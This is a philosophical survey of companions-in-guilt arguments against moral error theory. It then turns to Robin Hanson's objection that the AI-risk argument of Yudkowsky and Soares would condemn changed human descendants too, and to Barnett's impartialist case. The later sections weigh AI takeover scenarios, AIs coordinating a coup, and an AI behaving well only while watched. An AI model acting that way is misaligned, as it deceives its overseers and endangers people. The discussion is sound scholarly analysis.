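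Zhou and Borchert also consider a more cautious Alice, who thought magical beings very unlikely rather than impossible. If she comes upon a ghoul eating corpses in a graveyard, she can accept ghouls and remain doubtful about werewolves. Zhou and Borchert think the error theorist can't be cautious in this way about categorical reasons. Alice's doubts make sense because magical beings might exist and be rare, but they think it makes no sense to say that a property like being categorical is rare, or that sets are rare. This seems a little quick, because an error theorist might have no view about rarity and simply hold that anyone who posits a categorical reason of any sort has to justify it.

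Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, responds directly to this more modest position. If moral and epistemic reasons are both instances of a single relation, that of counting in favour of something, then a moral reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and an epistemic reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief. Anyone who accepts reasons for belief therefore already accepts the relation, and accepting moral reasons too adds more instances of it but no new kind of thing. We have good grounds for avoiding new kinds of thing, but much weaker grounds for limiting how many things we accept of a kind we already believe in. Much counts against a theory on which most of our moral talk is mistaken, and this outweighs those weaker grounds.

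Cosker-Rowland offers linguistic evidence that reasons for belief and reasons for action involve the same relation. The word "reason" doesn't have two separate meanings the way "bank" does, with its riverbanks and financial banks. We can also say, without it sounding odd, that a woman's drowning is a reason to believe that she needs help and to help her, using "reason" only once. Grammar is weak evidence about what exists, but it is enough to put some burden of proof on those who think there are two relations.

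Another example supports the other half of the case. Suppose you come back from an island in the South Pacific knowing that it has 246 inhabitants, that they got the internet on 3 December 2013 and that their favourite dish is passion fruit yoghurt. Your very young daughter answers every question about the island correctly, and you somehow know that there is no explanation for this. You would still be right to be sceptical of clairvoyants and faith healers, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to get the next question about the island wrong. One inexplicable success can remove your doubts about similar successes without removing your doubts about everything inexplicable. So the modest error theorist must show that moral reasons are more like faith healing than like the daughter's next answer about the island.

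Louise Hanson answers the dilemma differently. Cowie and Rowland report that she distinguishes a metaphysical reading of companions arguments from a dialectical one, and holds that this distinction is enough to rebut Cowie. Roughly, the metaphysical question is whether two subjects really stand or fall together, and the dialectical question is what someone who accepts one can consistently say against the other. Her example concerns moral deference, which means taking someone else's word that an act is wrong and is supposed to be a problem for moral realists.

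### Whether reasons for belief are anything more than evidence

Cowie acknowledged in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* that he had left a gap. If epistemic reasons exist and are categorical, then categorical reasons exist, and his critics said this was all they needed. So he looked for a difference in what makes categorical reasons queer.

The new argument turns on evidential support, which Cowie takes to be a matter of probability. Given some background information *b*, evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* when

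P(h | e and b) > P(h | b).

Suppose a departure board shows that your train leaves at 08.25, and seeing it raises your estimate of the chance that this is true from 5 percent to 98 percent. The board then supports the hypothesis that the train leaves at 08.25. An error theorist can accept this, but she will deny that you also have a categorical reason to believe the hypothesis. She already denies that torturing the innocent is wrong, so she is unlikely to be troubled by denying this too. Cowie argues that the only way to compel her to accept a categorical reason is to show that evidential support and epistemic reasons are the same thing.

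If evidence for a proposition is not the same as a reason to believe it, the moral error theorist can go on believing in evidence without believing in reasons, and realists have no premise to use against her. Cowie leans towards the view that the two are different because of trivial truths. You may have evidence about something that doesn't interest you and will never make any difference to you. The evidence supports the proposition, but it is hard to see why you ought to bother believing it. Perhaps evidence is like the rules of a game, which give you reasons only if you have a reason to play.

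Suppose instead that they are the same. Then reasons for belief are categorical, since the board supports the hypothesis whatever you would like to be true, but they are not queer, because they are facts about probability, which science needs anyway. Moral reasons have no such obvious explanation. The best candidate would be facts about what people want, but a categorical reason by definition cannot depend on those. So on this alternative the companionship claim is false. Cowie concludes that the companions argument fails on either alternative.

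Realists ask why "reason" should reduce to something harmless when applied to belief but not when applied to action. Cowie sketches several possible answers. One is that people act only when they want something but can form a belief without wanting anything, so an error theorist who thinks reasons must be able to motivate will have trouble only with categorical reasons for action. Another is that truth is the built-in aim of belief, and action has no comparable aim that could support morality. He admits these answers need more work.

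This is a better difference than self-defeat because it explains why being categorical might be suspicious in one domain but not in another, as with the gills of Lillehammer's gird. Realists therefore have to show either that the reduction fails or that a similar one would work for morality.

Zhou and Borchert try both, mainly against the error theorist Jonas Olson, who has proposed several reductions. They imagine a party at which some friends consult a Ouija board. The board gets many ordinary questions wrong and then gives the right lottery numbers. Anyone who believed it would be irrational, even if it did have a magical connection to the lottery, so reasons for belief cannot just be whatever reliably leads to truth. The objection is weaker against Cowie, who allows the probabilities to depend on what a person already believes, because nobody at the party had grounds for trusting a board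 that had just been wrong about so much.

Their other argument is more promising. In 2018 Olson suggested that reasons for belief come from the function of belief, which is to help us find our way around the world by carrying largely correct information. But David Copp, a realist, has given a similar account of morality, in which the function of moral norms is to help people cope with the problems of living together. Olson would need to explain why an appeal to function works for belief but not for morality. If it works for both, the difference between them disappears.

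Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, turns the error theorists' own arguments against them in a similar way. Stephen Finlay holds that moral reasons are always relative to some end or standard, and so are not categorical in any strong sense. Error theorists reject this as a misreading of what moral reasons are. Das argues that, by the standards they use to reject Finlay's view, epistemic reasons for belief are strongly categorical if and only if moral reasons are. He also concludes that the real disagreement is over what we mean by epistemic reasons, since both sides can agree that such reasons exist in some form.

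Guy Fletcher concedes that reasons for belief may reduce to facts about truth, and proposes prudence, our reasons to look after our own future, as a different companion for morality. He claims that if the arguments for moral error theory work, nothing is ever good or bad for anybody. Wouter Kalf replies that prudence could reduce to pleasure as easily as reasons for belief reduce to truth, and that an error theory of prudence would in any case be easier to accept than one about reasons for belief, since we could still argue. *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* rejects three versions of the prudence-based objection, including one that, like Fletcher's, relies on the claim that prudential reasons are irreducible.

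### Accepting that there are no reasons for belief

Some error theorists have accepted the conclusion. In his earlier work, Olson held that there are no irreducible reasons for belief, but he still allowed for hypothetical reasons, which depend on what a person wants, and for reasons that come with a role or an activity. On this view, someone who wants the truth has a hypothetical reason to follow the evidence.

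Zhou and Borchert doubt that hypothetical reasons are as unproblematic as they look. Suppose you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, but you watch television tonight instead of reading the book. If your reason to read consists only in your wish to pass and the fact that reading would help, only three things could have happened: you didn't really want to pass, you wanted to watch television more, or you failed to see that reading would help. They argue that none of these is the failure we have in mind when we call somebody irrational. To make sense of that criticism, we need a relation of favouring that does not depend on your wants, which is what Olson finds queer. He could consistently reply that we should stop calling people irrational in that sense, but then he would no longer be offering a milder substitute for reasons.

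Bart Streumer holds that all normative judgements are mistaken, including judgements about what we have reason to believe. This theory could be true even if nobody has any reason to believe it, as Cowie and Zhou and Borchert all point out, so the usual complaint that it defeats itself is strictly wrong. Cuneo's charge that such a theory is "toothless" seems fairer, since Streumer cannot consistently tell us that his arguments give us a reason to agree with him. *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox* makes a stronger charge of incoherence, based on an analogy with the puzzle that G. E. Moore found in sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but there is something wrong with asserting it.

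Zhou and Borchert prefer an objection in the spirit of another part of Moore's work. According to Streumer's theory, somebody in pain could not possibly have a reason to believe that they are in pain. A long philosophical argument is more likely to contain a mistake than this claim is to be true. Similarly, people who first hear Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible are right to go on believing in motion, even if they can't say where Zeno went wrong.

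Streumer defends his theory by arguing that nobody can believe it. He says that anyone who understands the theory sees that it implies there is no reason to believe it, and that you cannot believe something while thinking there is no reason to. So even if the theory is true, we should expect to be certain that it is false, and he thinks this certainty should not count against it.

The defence depends on a strict notion of belief. For Streumer, someone believes a claim only if they are very confident of it, understand it adequately, accept what they think follows from it, and do not think that there is no reason to believe it. Zhou and Borchert give counterexamples to all four conditions. Someone can guess that there are 354 jelly beans in a jar and, in an everyday sense, believe it without being confident. Many people believe in quantum entanglement without understanding it. A philosophy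 student convinced by a sceptical argument that nobody has a reason to believe anything may still believe that lunch is at one. Streumer says that his use of "belief" is partly stipulative. But his critics are talking about belief in the ordinary sense, and if people can believe the theory in that sense, he has not explained away the critics' refusal to believe it.

Zhou and Borchert conclude that each way of rejecting the parity argument has a drawback. Cowie's special property weakens the main motive for moral error theory, Olson's reductions either lose the normative force of reasons for belief or let realists reduce morality in the same way, and Streumer's theory is not believable. Mustafa Khuramy and Erik Schulz answered such objections in 2025 in *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, and they are probably right that the objections won't move people who already disbelieve in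 categorical reasons. But that doesn't settle whether someone who is still undecided should give up reasons for belief.

### Mathematics, and arguments that the parallel does not reach

Mathematics was used as a companion in guilt before belief was. In the early eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke likened denying that one should save an innocent life when one easily could to denying an obvious truth of geometry. The modern version answers the worry that we couldn't find out about moral facts, if there are any, because they have no location and don't cause anything. The same is true of numbers, yet few people conclude that nobody knows any arithmetic.

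Cowie and Rowland describe two difficulties with defending morality by comparing it to mathematics. First, scepticism about mathematics is less absurd than it sounds, since philosophers of mathematics have developed the same worry about numbers independently of ethics. Second, W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers because our best scientific theories cannot do without them, but it is much less clear that science needs moral facts.

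Unlike moral facts, numbers are indispensable to science. This is a substantial difference, but its relevance depends on the sceptic's argument. It matters a great deal if the sceptic objects that we have no reason to believe in moral facts, since science gives us a reason to believe in numbers. But if the objection is that nobody could find out about things that have no effects, the role of numbers in science doesn't explain how mathematicians find out about them. Philosophers still dispute how much the difference matters.

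Cowie modelled his special property on Quine and Putnam's argument about numbers. People who accept that argument believe in the numbers that science needs without concluding that every other abstract object exists too, and Cowie proposed treating reasons for belief the same way. Cosker-Rowland answers that Quine and Putnam's followers rule out the other objects by a further principle, that only what science needs exists. The matching principle for Cowie would be that a thing exists only if denying it is self-defeating. As Zhou and Borchert remark, this would rule out virtually everything.

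Error theorists also have arguments that don't involve categorical reasons. Richard Joyce and Olson have both used one about what best explains our beliefs. Natural selection favoured accurate beliefs about cliffs and predators, so the best explanation of those beliefs includes cliffs and predators. It favoured moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors to survive and cooperate, and that explanation works equally well whether or not anything is really wrong. By Ockham's razor, we shouldn't believe in things that we don't need in order to explain anything, so we should believe that there are no moral facts.

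Showing that reasons for belief are categorical does not answer this argument. The realist also needs to claim that facts about reasons for belief are as unnecessary in explanations as moral facts, and Wittwer grants that they may be. For example, our ancestors may have trusted induction because those who did so survived. But Wittwer denies that this threatens reasons for belief. Ockham's razor is itself a rule about what we should believe, so anyone who uses it to reject such rules has to rely on one of them, and no rational person could carry the argument through. The argument against moral facts does not have this flaw, so the two cases are not alike.

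The obvious reply for realists is that they never wanted to carry the argument through, only to show that the error theorist's reasoning leads to absurdity when applied consistently. Wittwer's conclusion seems to be just such an absurdity. Zhou and Borchert make a similar complaint about Jack Woods's argument, on which Wittwer builds. They say it repeats Cowie's with "self-effacing" in place of "self-defeating". Even so, Wittwer is right that parity over one feature does not guarantee parity over another, and that realists have to argue for each separately.

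Joyce complains that companions arguments confuse a position with one argument for it, since he has other arguments for the position. He also argues from moral disagreement and from morality's links to free will and to what people deserve, and he thinks many of these arguments have no counterpart for belief. Cowie and Rowland reply that he must still show that such links are essential to morality. If our moral judgements could survive without the idea of desert, a problem with desert is not by itself a problem with morality.

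### An error theory that spares belief

Rowland (2020), a defender of the companions strategy, gives the clearest example of narrowing the argument. *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* replaces the premise that there are no categorical reasons with a claim about only one kind of reason.

Alice is standing on Beth's foot and hurting her. One reason for Alice to move is that pain is bad. Another is that Beth has the authority to demand that she move. Philosophers call a reason second-personal if it depends on somebody's authority to make a demand. Promises give reasons of this kind, because the person you promised can hold you to the promise or release you from it. Reasons for belief don't depend on such authority. The dinosaur bones in a museum are a reason to believe that there were dinosaurs even if nobody is entitled to demand that you believe it.

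The narrowed theory claims that moral right and wrong require second-personal reasons that don't reduce to customs or desires, and that there are no such reasons. It can therefore be true even if there are categorical reasons for belief. Rowland thinks a reply can succeed only if morality involves some new kind of property that reasons for belief do not. The narrowed theory meets this condition, because it takes morality to involve the power to change what other people have reason to do by commanding, consenting or promising.

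Narrowing the argument also has drawbacks. Mackie needed only the familiar idea that moral reasons don't depend on what we want. Rowland has to show that an act is wrong only if somebody could legitimately demand that we not do it, and supports this by appealing to the connection between wrongdoing and blame. The conclusion is also smaller. Even if it is true, the badness of Beth's pain may still be a categorical reason for Alice to move her foot, although Alice would not wrong Beth by leaving it there.

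### Lessons for other parity objections

Before looking for differences between two cases, one should check whether the original premise rules things out or only counts against them. If the neighbour who wants the playground closed holds that no place where children break their arms may stay open, then schools are a counterexample, and he can't save his rule by pointing out that schools are necessary. If he says only that a broken arm counts against a place, he can agree that schools are worth the risk and still ask whether the playground is. Cowie's special property works when the premise is something to be weighed, but fails when the premise allows no exceptions. Weighing gives a weaker result, though, because the neighbour then has to discuss how much good the playground does.

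A difference between the two cases supports the original argument if it explains why the feature they share is a problem in one and not in the other. Being more confident about the companion isn't enough, because that confidence is what makes the comparison useful. One should also check whether the same defence would work for the argument's target. Olson appeals to the function of belief to explain how reasons for belief might avoid the problem, but Copp claims that morality has a function too.

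People can nearly always accept the conclusion about the companion without contradicting themselves, so the charge of self-contradiction usually fails. It is better to ask what else they need the companion for. Streumer, for example, can deny that there are reasons for belief, but then he can't offer us reasons to believe his theory. Someone who accepts the conclusion but says that something almost as good as the companion survives has to explain why the same isn't true in the original case.

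Narrowing the original argument, or switching to a different one, may well avoid the objection, as Rowland's second-personal theory avoids the comparison with belief. But the new conclusion may rule out less than the old one did.

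## Robin Hanson's case that the argument condemns any changed descendants

Long before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Hanson expected our descendants to have unfamiliar values. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by ems, computer emulations of human brains. A critique of it on Econlib (2016) quotes his prediction that our descendants' habits and attitudes will differ from ours about as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. Hanson thinks we underestimate the difference because historical novels make our ancestors seem more modern than they were, and science fiction similarly misleads us about our descendants. The critic replies that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed.

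### Unaligned descendants without AI

In 2023, Hanson turned this expectation into an argument about the fear of AI. He started from three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Past trends and our best theories suggest that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

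Hanson inferred that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. AI researchers call a system aligned if it has the goals its makers would want it to have. He said our descendants were never going to be aligned in that sense, even without AI.

The size of the increase determines whether we will ever meet these people. At fifty times today's rate, ten years would bring as much cultural change as five centuries would now. Someone could then spend their old age among younger adults who held the power and were at least as far from them in outlook as we are from the Tudors. Hanson thinks the two groups might well come into conflict. If so, we can't dismiss the comparison with AI by saying that our strange descendants will arrive too late to hurt us.

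The second assumption is the weakest. A rough correlation over 100,000 years doesn't show that values would keep up with a sudden jump in economic growth. It is also hard to see what could speed up the economy fiftyfold except machines that do most of the thinking, so it is less clear that all this would happen without AI.

Hanson compares this future with the one that frightens people most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills us all. He finds three main differences. The AI is made of "metal and math" rather than born and raised by parents, and he doubts that this can matter so much. It changes much faster, which he finds implausible. And a lone AI is less likely than a world of successors to respect the property of obsolete humans.

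Hanson takes this last difference more seriously. If many successors gradually displaced us, they might let us retire quietly and live off our investments. But he thinks this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

Most people who answered Hanson's questions on Twitter worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans. They presumed that unaligned humans would still share much more of what we value than AIs would, but he found they couldn't explain why. He points out that they must also believe human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed many times faster than it does today, and he asks how sure they are of that.

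Hanson also thinks people fear AI because they are vaguely optimistic about the future until somebody describes it in plausible detail, and then they want to stop it. He thinks the public reacted this way to nuclear energy fifty years ago, and that chatbots have now given people a similarly vivid glimpse of a world full of AIs. This may explain why so many people became afraid at once, but their fear could still be justified.

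### The general premise

In his 2025 review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson no longer needs a forecast of economic growth. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasoning applies to our descendants. His paraphrase of the book, divided into steps, runs roughly like this:

1. If selection or training shaped a mind, we cannot predict what it will want in new conditions.
2. Most of the things it could want would lead it to kill creatures weaker than itself.
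3. So once it is powerful enough, it will kill them.
4. Joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare, so no given process of selection or training is likely to produce them.
5. So the future such a mind makes will contain little of value.

None of these steps is specific to computers. Selection and training will also change our descendants, who will be more powerful than many other creatures, so the same steps imply that they will be killers with joyless lives. Hanson considers whether AIs may change faster and whether human desires may be harder to change, but he thinks neither difference is large.

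To show how much the reasoning would prove, Hanson divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". Suppose "us" means the descendants of today's Icelanders and "them" means everybody else's descendants. By 2300 both groups will have changed. According to the reasoning, nobody can predict what the larger group will want, and it will be far more powerful than the Icelanders, so it will kill them. Icelanders should therefore stop the rest of the world from having changed descendants. The same reasoning would work for left-handed people or any other small group. Hanson adds that, according to the last step, neither group will be happy anyway, so it is hard to see why anybody should care.

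This is a good parody, but it includes an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares don't need. The people outside Iceland are not a single agent with a plan, whereas a superintelligence might be. A reader made a related point on Hanson's behalf in a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they all fought on the same side, but they don't think of themselves as a side, and AIs might not either. An AI that wanted to organise a coup would have to tell other AIs about it, and any of them might reveal it.

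So a defender of the argument can reject the division into us and them, but then needs to explain why AIs would act together, or why one AI would be strong enough to act alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single superintelligence to be strong enough. But this is a claim about how power will be distributed, and it doesn't follow from the unpredictability of values.

### Whether nothing is predictable, or only the details

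The objection depends on how general the first step is, and Hanson's wording of it varies. In his paraphrase, knowing how a mind was trained "tells you little" about what it will want. When he lists the claims he doubts, he states it more strongly, as the claim that one can predict nothing at all.

The passages he quotes from the book are closer to the milder version. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the link between an AI's training and its eventual concerns would be complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance and "possibly not predictable in principle". But in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, they also predict that a superintelligence would most likely investigate the world by calculating how useful new information would be, without feeling curious. They say it is significantly easier to predict that AIs won't care about human-like curiosity. They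 could not rank predictions this way if they thought nothing was predictable.

In *If AIs are trained on human data …*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether training an AI on human data makes it more likely to value what people value, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the problem to waiting for monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the spelling improves the chances astronomically, but they are still hopeless. Human writing may similarly leave an AI with drives related to love or friendship, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome requires the AI to care about these things in exactly the right way.

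A reader of Hanson's review made the same distinction in the comments. He took Yudkowsky to mean that you could not have predicted from our ancestors' diet that we would love ice cream rather than raw bear fat with honey and salt. On this reading, we can predict something about a mind's values, but not the details. Hanson answered that the argument needs more than this, because if we could predict the broad features of AIs' values, we could make AIs with broad features that we liked.

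Hanson's answer poses a dilemma for defenders of the argument for AI risk. If values with the right broad features are enough for a good future, and developers can predict which training methods produce them, the argument fails. If the details matter too, the argument relies on the fragility of value, and we can't predict the details of our descendants' values either. Defenders could reply that our descendants will get many more of the details right, which may well be true. But then the argument no longer rests mainly on the premise that selection and training have unpredictable results.

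Two readers of a 2026 repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* disagreed about how much one could have predicted. Falk Lieder argued that our taste for sucralose was foreseeable. Any creature of limited intelligence needs detectors for when it has achieved something useful, such as finding energy-rich food. These detectors check only a few features, and only as precisely as past conditions required, so a new substance that shares those features will trigger them falsely. If researchers can predict similar failures in AI systems, they may be able to prevent them or keep the systems out of situations that cause them.

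Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, or for poetry, chess, comedy and monasteries. Lieder's theory might tell us that some failure is very likely without telling us which. This supports the milder version of the premise. But most of Grunewald's examples are things we are glad to have, so an unpredictable result need not be a bad one. (We would probably think so whatever the result had been, since our tastes are part of it.)

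One commenter, whom Hanson addressed as an author of the book, offered a different defence. The commenter wrote that most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, but this doesn't mean that any change to an engine will break it. Random changes to the blueprint will certainly ruin it, but changes made with knowledge and good intentions may be fine. Similarly, good things survive into the future because creatures who love fun deliberately make others who love it too.

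On this account, change causes trouble only when it is unguided. Hanson replied that the book doesn't discuss knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they are really more feasible for human descendants than for AIs. The question is fair, because few people would say that anyone has been guiding human culture. Someone who accepts the comparison with engines seems committed to thinking that unguided cultural change would eventually ruin our descendants as well.

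Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they regard culture as minor compared with DNA, but their supplement suggests otherwise. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they credit Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, with an important role in ending slavery. They would like to think that people would have rejected slavery without it, but conclude that moral progress was more fragile than that. They add that the modern world is too young to show whether such universalism would last once people stopped sincerely believing the religion behind it.

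They do think that culture had these effects only because it acted on human brains, and that an AI raised like a child would respond differently, so they have a reason to expect worse from AIs. But they also think that human kindness towards strangers depended on a series of accidents and might not last, which makes it harder for them to say that our descendants' values are safe.

On a more sympathetic reading, the book's premise is about AI from the beginning. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith states it as the claim that AIs grown by contemporary machine learning will have a complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives. He thinks the concern is serious, though he is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability. Some sentences Hanson quotes fit this reading, such as one about AIs "created by any method remotely resembling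 the current methods".

If this is the premise, it doesn't apply to our descendants, and Hanson's general argument doesn't address it. But Yudkowsky and Soares still need a reason to believe the premise, and their best-known reason is the analogy with evolution. That analogy supports a general lesson about minds produced by selection or training, and humans are the main example of such minds. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against their use of evolution than against the premise itself. They could avoid the objection by relying on evidence about how AI systems behave.

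### Rare joy and early influence

Hanson doubts the book's claim about prediction, its claim that joy is rare, and its claim that people can influence an AI only early on.

Hanson says only that joy seems likely to be common. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for the opposite view. They guess that pain began as a reflex for pulling away from damage, that evolution later built a general signal for "don't do that again", and that our ancestors learned to anticipate the signal and avoid whatever might cause it. A different kind of mind might want two hundred things, score each possible action by how much of them it expected to get, and change its predictions when an action went badly, without feeling pain.

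They also argue that such a mind would not choose to acquire happiness. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes can foresee that a happier version of itself would be glad of the change. But it can also foresee that this version would spend resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it would refuse.

These examples show that joyless minds are possible and have no particular reason to become joyful, but not how common joy is among the minds that people or nature are likely to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the cube example also works in reverse, since you would not swallow a pill that made you care only about titanium cubes, even though you would be content afterwards. By the same logic, descendants who begin with a capacity for joy have a reason to keep it. So the parity objection is weaker here than Hanson allows.

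One of Hanson's readers objected that selection starting from humans would modify humans, not create something alien. Hanson replied that his conclusion followed directly from the book's claims that happiness is rare and evolved change is hard to predict. But children are modified copies of their parents, so a trait that is very rare among all possible minds can still be common in a particular family. Hanson's conclusion would follow if each new generation were instead a random draw from all possible minds. Unpredictable changes might still remove happiness after many generations, but its rarity alone doesn't show that they will.

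Hanson's doubt about the claim of early influence is different because it does not depend on any comparison with descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem would be easier to solve if researchers had many decades and could retry after every failure, but they believe a powerful AI won't allow a second attempt. Hanson thinks there might instead be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

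In the comments on the repost, Vasco Grilo supported this view with a passage by Maarten Boudry about dogs. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and exclude the ones that attack people, so most dogs are friendly. Companies likewise choose which AI models to develop and release, and they mostly want cooperative ones. This is a reason for optimism as long as people control the selection. There is little reason for optimism if they lose control, or if an AI behaves well only because it knows what the companies want.

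### AIs as our descendants

Hanson also argues that AIs will be more like us than people fear. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the whole position, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and steal, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson, on this reading, denies both claims and concludes that the greater fear is mere partiality towards our own group. He calls this partiality "othering" the AIs.

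In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines your genes broadly, as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been in culture instead of DNA. He argues that because we want AIs to share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, love, friendship, music, law and liberty. AIs will pass these tendencies on when they help to build better AIs, so by his definition they carry our genes.

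Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth because space is much bigger, so its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone who stayed behind. He thinks this fear is a mistake because nobody lives in space yet, so its future inhabitants are simply some of our descendants. We evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals, he argues, but natural selection does not favour creatures that fight their own offspring.

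The appeal to natural selection is weak, because selection doesn't favour contraception either, and most people are untroubled by that. Calling AIs our descendants also does little to settle whether we should fear them. We have less reason to fear them if they really inherit love and friendship, but that would be true whatever we called them. If they don't inherit these traits, they carry fewer of our genes on Hanson's own definition, and the label won't make them kinder. A critic on Econlib similarly complained that Hanson's readiness in *The Age of Em* to count ems as our descendants was a philosophical position, not a finding of social science.

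The main question, then, is whether AIs will inherit our values. Hanson thinks they will, mainly because developers will design them to fit smoothly into jobs and other social roles that humans have shaped. He also expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith objects that Hanson is too quick to infer human-like values from fitting into the economy. An actor can play a loving father for years without loving the child. Similarly, an AI could be an excellent nurse or accountant because training rewarded good work, even if it would behave differently given the chance.

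Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law would continue to protect us if AIs had most of the hard power. Property rights protect the weak only while someone strong is willing to enforce them. Hanson conceded the same about human descendants in 2023, when he said that obsolete people could not be sure of keeping their investments. So he can fairly claim that the two cases are similar in this respect, but the similarity doesn't make either of them safe.

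Hanson's two lines of argument are compatible, but they lead to different objections. If our descendants will be very strange, the argument about AI may prove too much. If AIs will be rather familiar, one of that argument's premises is false, and he doesn't need the comparison with descendants. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* combines the two when it describes his view that AIs start out fairly human-like and keep many aspects of us even as they become very strange. It replies that earlier humans don't endorse value drift, so the fact that drift will happen anyway is no reason to be content with it.

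Hanson thinks that insisting on strict alignment amounts to enslaving our own offspring. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he adds that people who want to hold digital minds to today's dominant culture do not appreciate how incoherent and maladaptive that culture is.

### Barnett's appeal to impartiality

Matthew Barnett, another critic of the usual case for AI risk, goes further and has called it largely arbitrary, from an impartial standpoint, to privilege human values over those of AIs. His fullest argument is in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), which starts from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being in the universe. Utilitarians don't care whose well-being it is, so if AIs can have satisfied preferences or happy experiences, these count as much as ours. It makes no difference in itself whether the AIs want what humans want.

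Barnett allows that alignment would matter to a utilitarian if it made conscious beings more likely, but he doubts it would. Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness has evolved more than once and may arise in many complex minds. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way.

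The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned against thinking of AIs as our children. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises profit. Barnett replies that even such an AI might enjoy achieving its goals. The desire for a luxury wristwatch is not obviously nobler than the desire for a paperclip, but getting the watch can be good for a person.

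Barnett also doesn't think humans would fill the universe with happy beings if they stayed in charge. Few humans are total utilitarians, and most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs that learned from human writing would probably share many of our moral concepts, and some might be more utilitarian than we are. He concludes that the value of alignment, for a total utilitarian, is very uncertain and may be close to zero.

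In the discussion of the post, a critic answered with a toy model. Suppose a creature with our moral concepts could hold any of a million values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its own set of *S* values at random. Yours has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being among them, and would then get a weight of 1/*S*. Its expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, a thousandth of what the aligned AI gives it.

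Barnett asked whether the critic would say the same about the next generation of humans. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement five hundred years ago, so human values can evidently change a great deal. The critic replied that future humans will share much more of his background than AIs will, so their values should be closer to his.

One can add this to the model. Suppose that our successors copy a fraction *r* of their values from us and draw the rest at random. The expected weight of your value is then

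*r*/1,000 + (1 − *r*)/1,000,000.

If *r* is 0.9, your value keeps about 90 percent of its original weight, and if *r* is 0.1, about 10 percent. The same formula applies to AIs and human descendants, so anyone who fears AIs more has to believe that AIs will copy much less than descendants will. The model also treats a future's worth as proportional to the weight it gives to your values. Someone who believes that value is fragile would deny this and expect even a small random part to do enormous damage.

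Yudkowsky and Soares have a cosmopolitan idea of value, and they disagree with Barnett about the facts, not about the ideal of impartiality. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Barnett's examples show that an AI civilisation could be full of satisfied beings, but they don't show that this is likely.

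Impartiality also does little to answer the fear that AIs will kill people now alive. Barnett agrees that this would be very bad, but he thinks it would not be far worse than what will happen anyway, since billions of people will die of old age over the next several decades. He rejects as speciesist the idea that the human species has a special value beyond the lives of its members. But he accepts that aligning AI is clearly worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

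## The reply that AIs differ from human descendants in ways that matter

Most people who fear AI don't want to condemn their great-grandchildren, so they are likely to answer Hanson by denying the companionship claim. His critics have proposed five differences between AIs and human descendants. They say that people pass on their values deliberately, that human values change partly in ways earlier people would accept on reflection, that distant descendants will live too late to hurt us, that human cultures change slowly, and that our descendants will share our biology and our kind of childhood. A difference is useful only if it helps defend one of the premises, and some of these support only one of the two conclusions, either that AIs will kill us or that their future will be worthless.

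### Welcoming some changes and not others

Hanson suspects that people who dread strange AIs simply dislike change. If so, the differences between AIs and human descendants hardly matter, because the same people would dread their own descendants too. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, responds with a thought experiment in which aliens give humanity a machine that alters the DNA of eggs and sperm so that the children care only about building pyramids in honour of the sun god Ra. The children eat and drink only to keep working, and they would enslave the rest of humanity to the project if they could. Parents who refuse to use this machine are surely doing nothing wrong.

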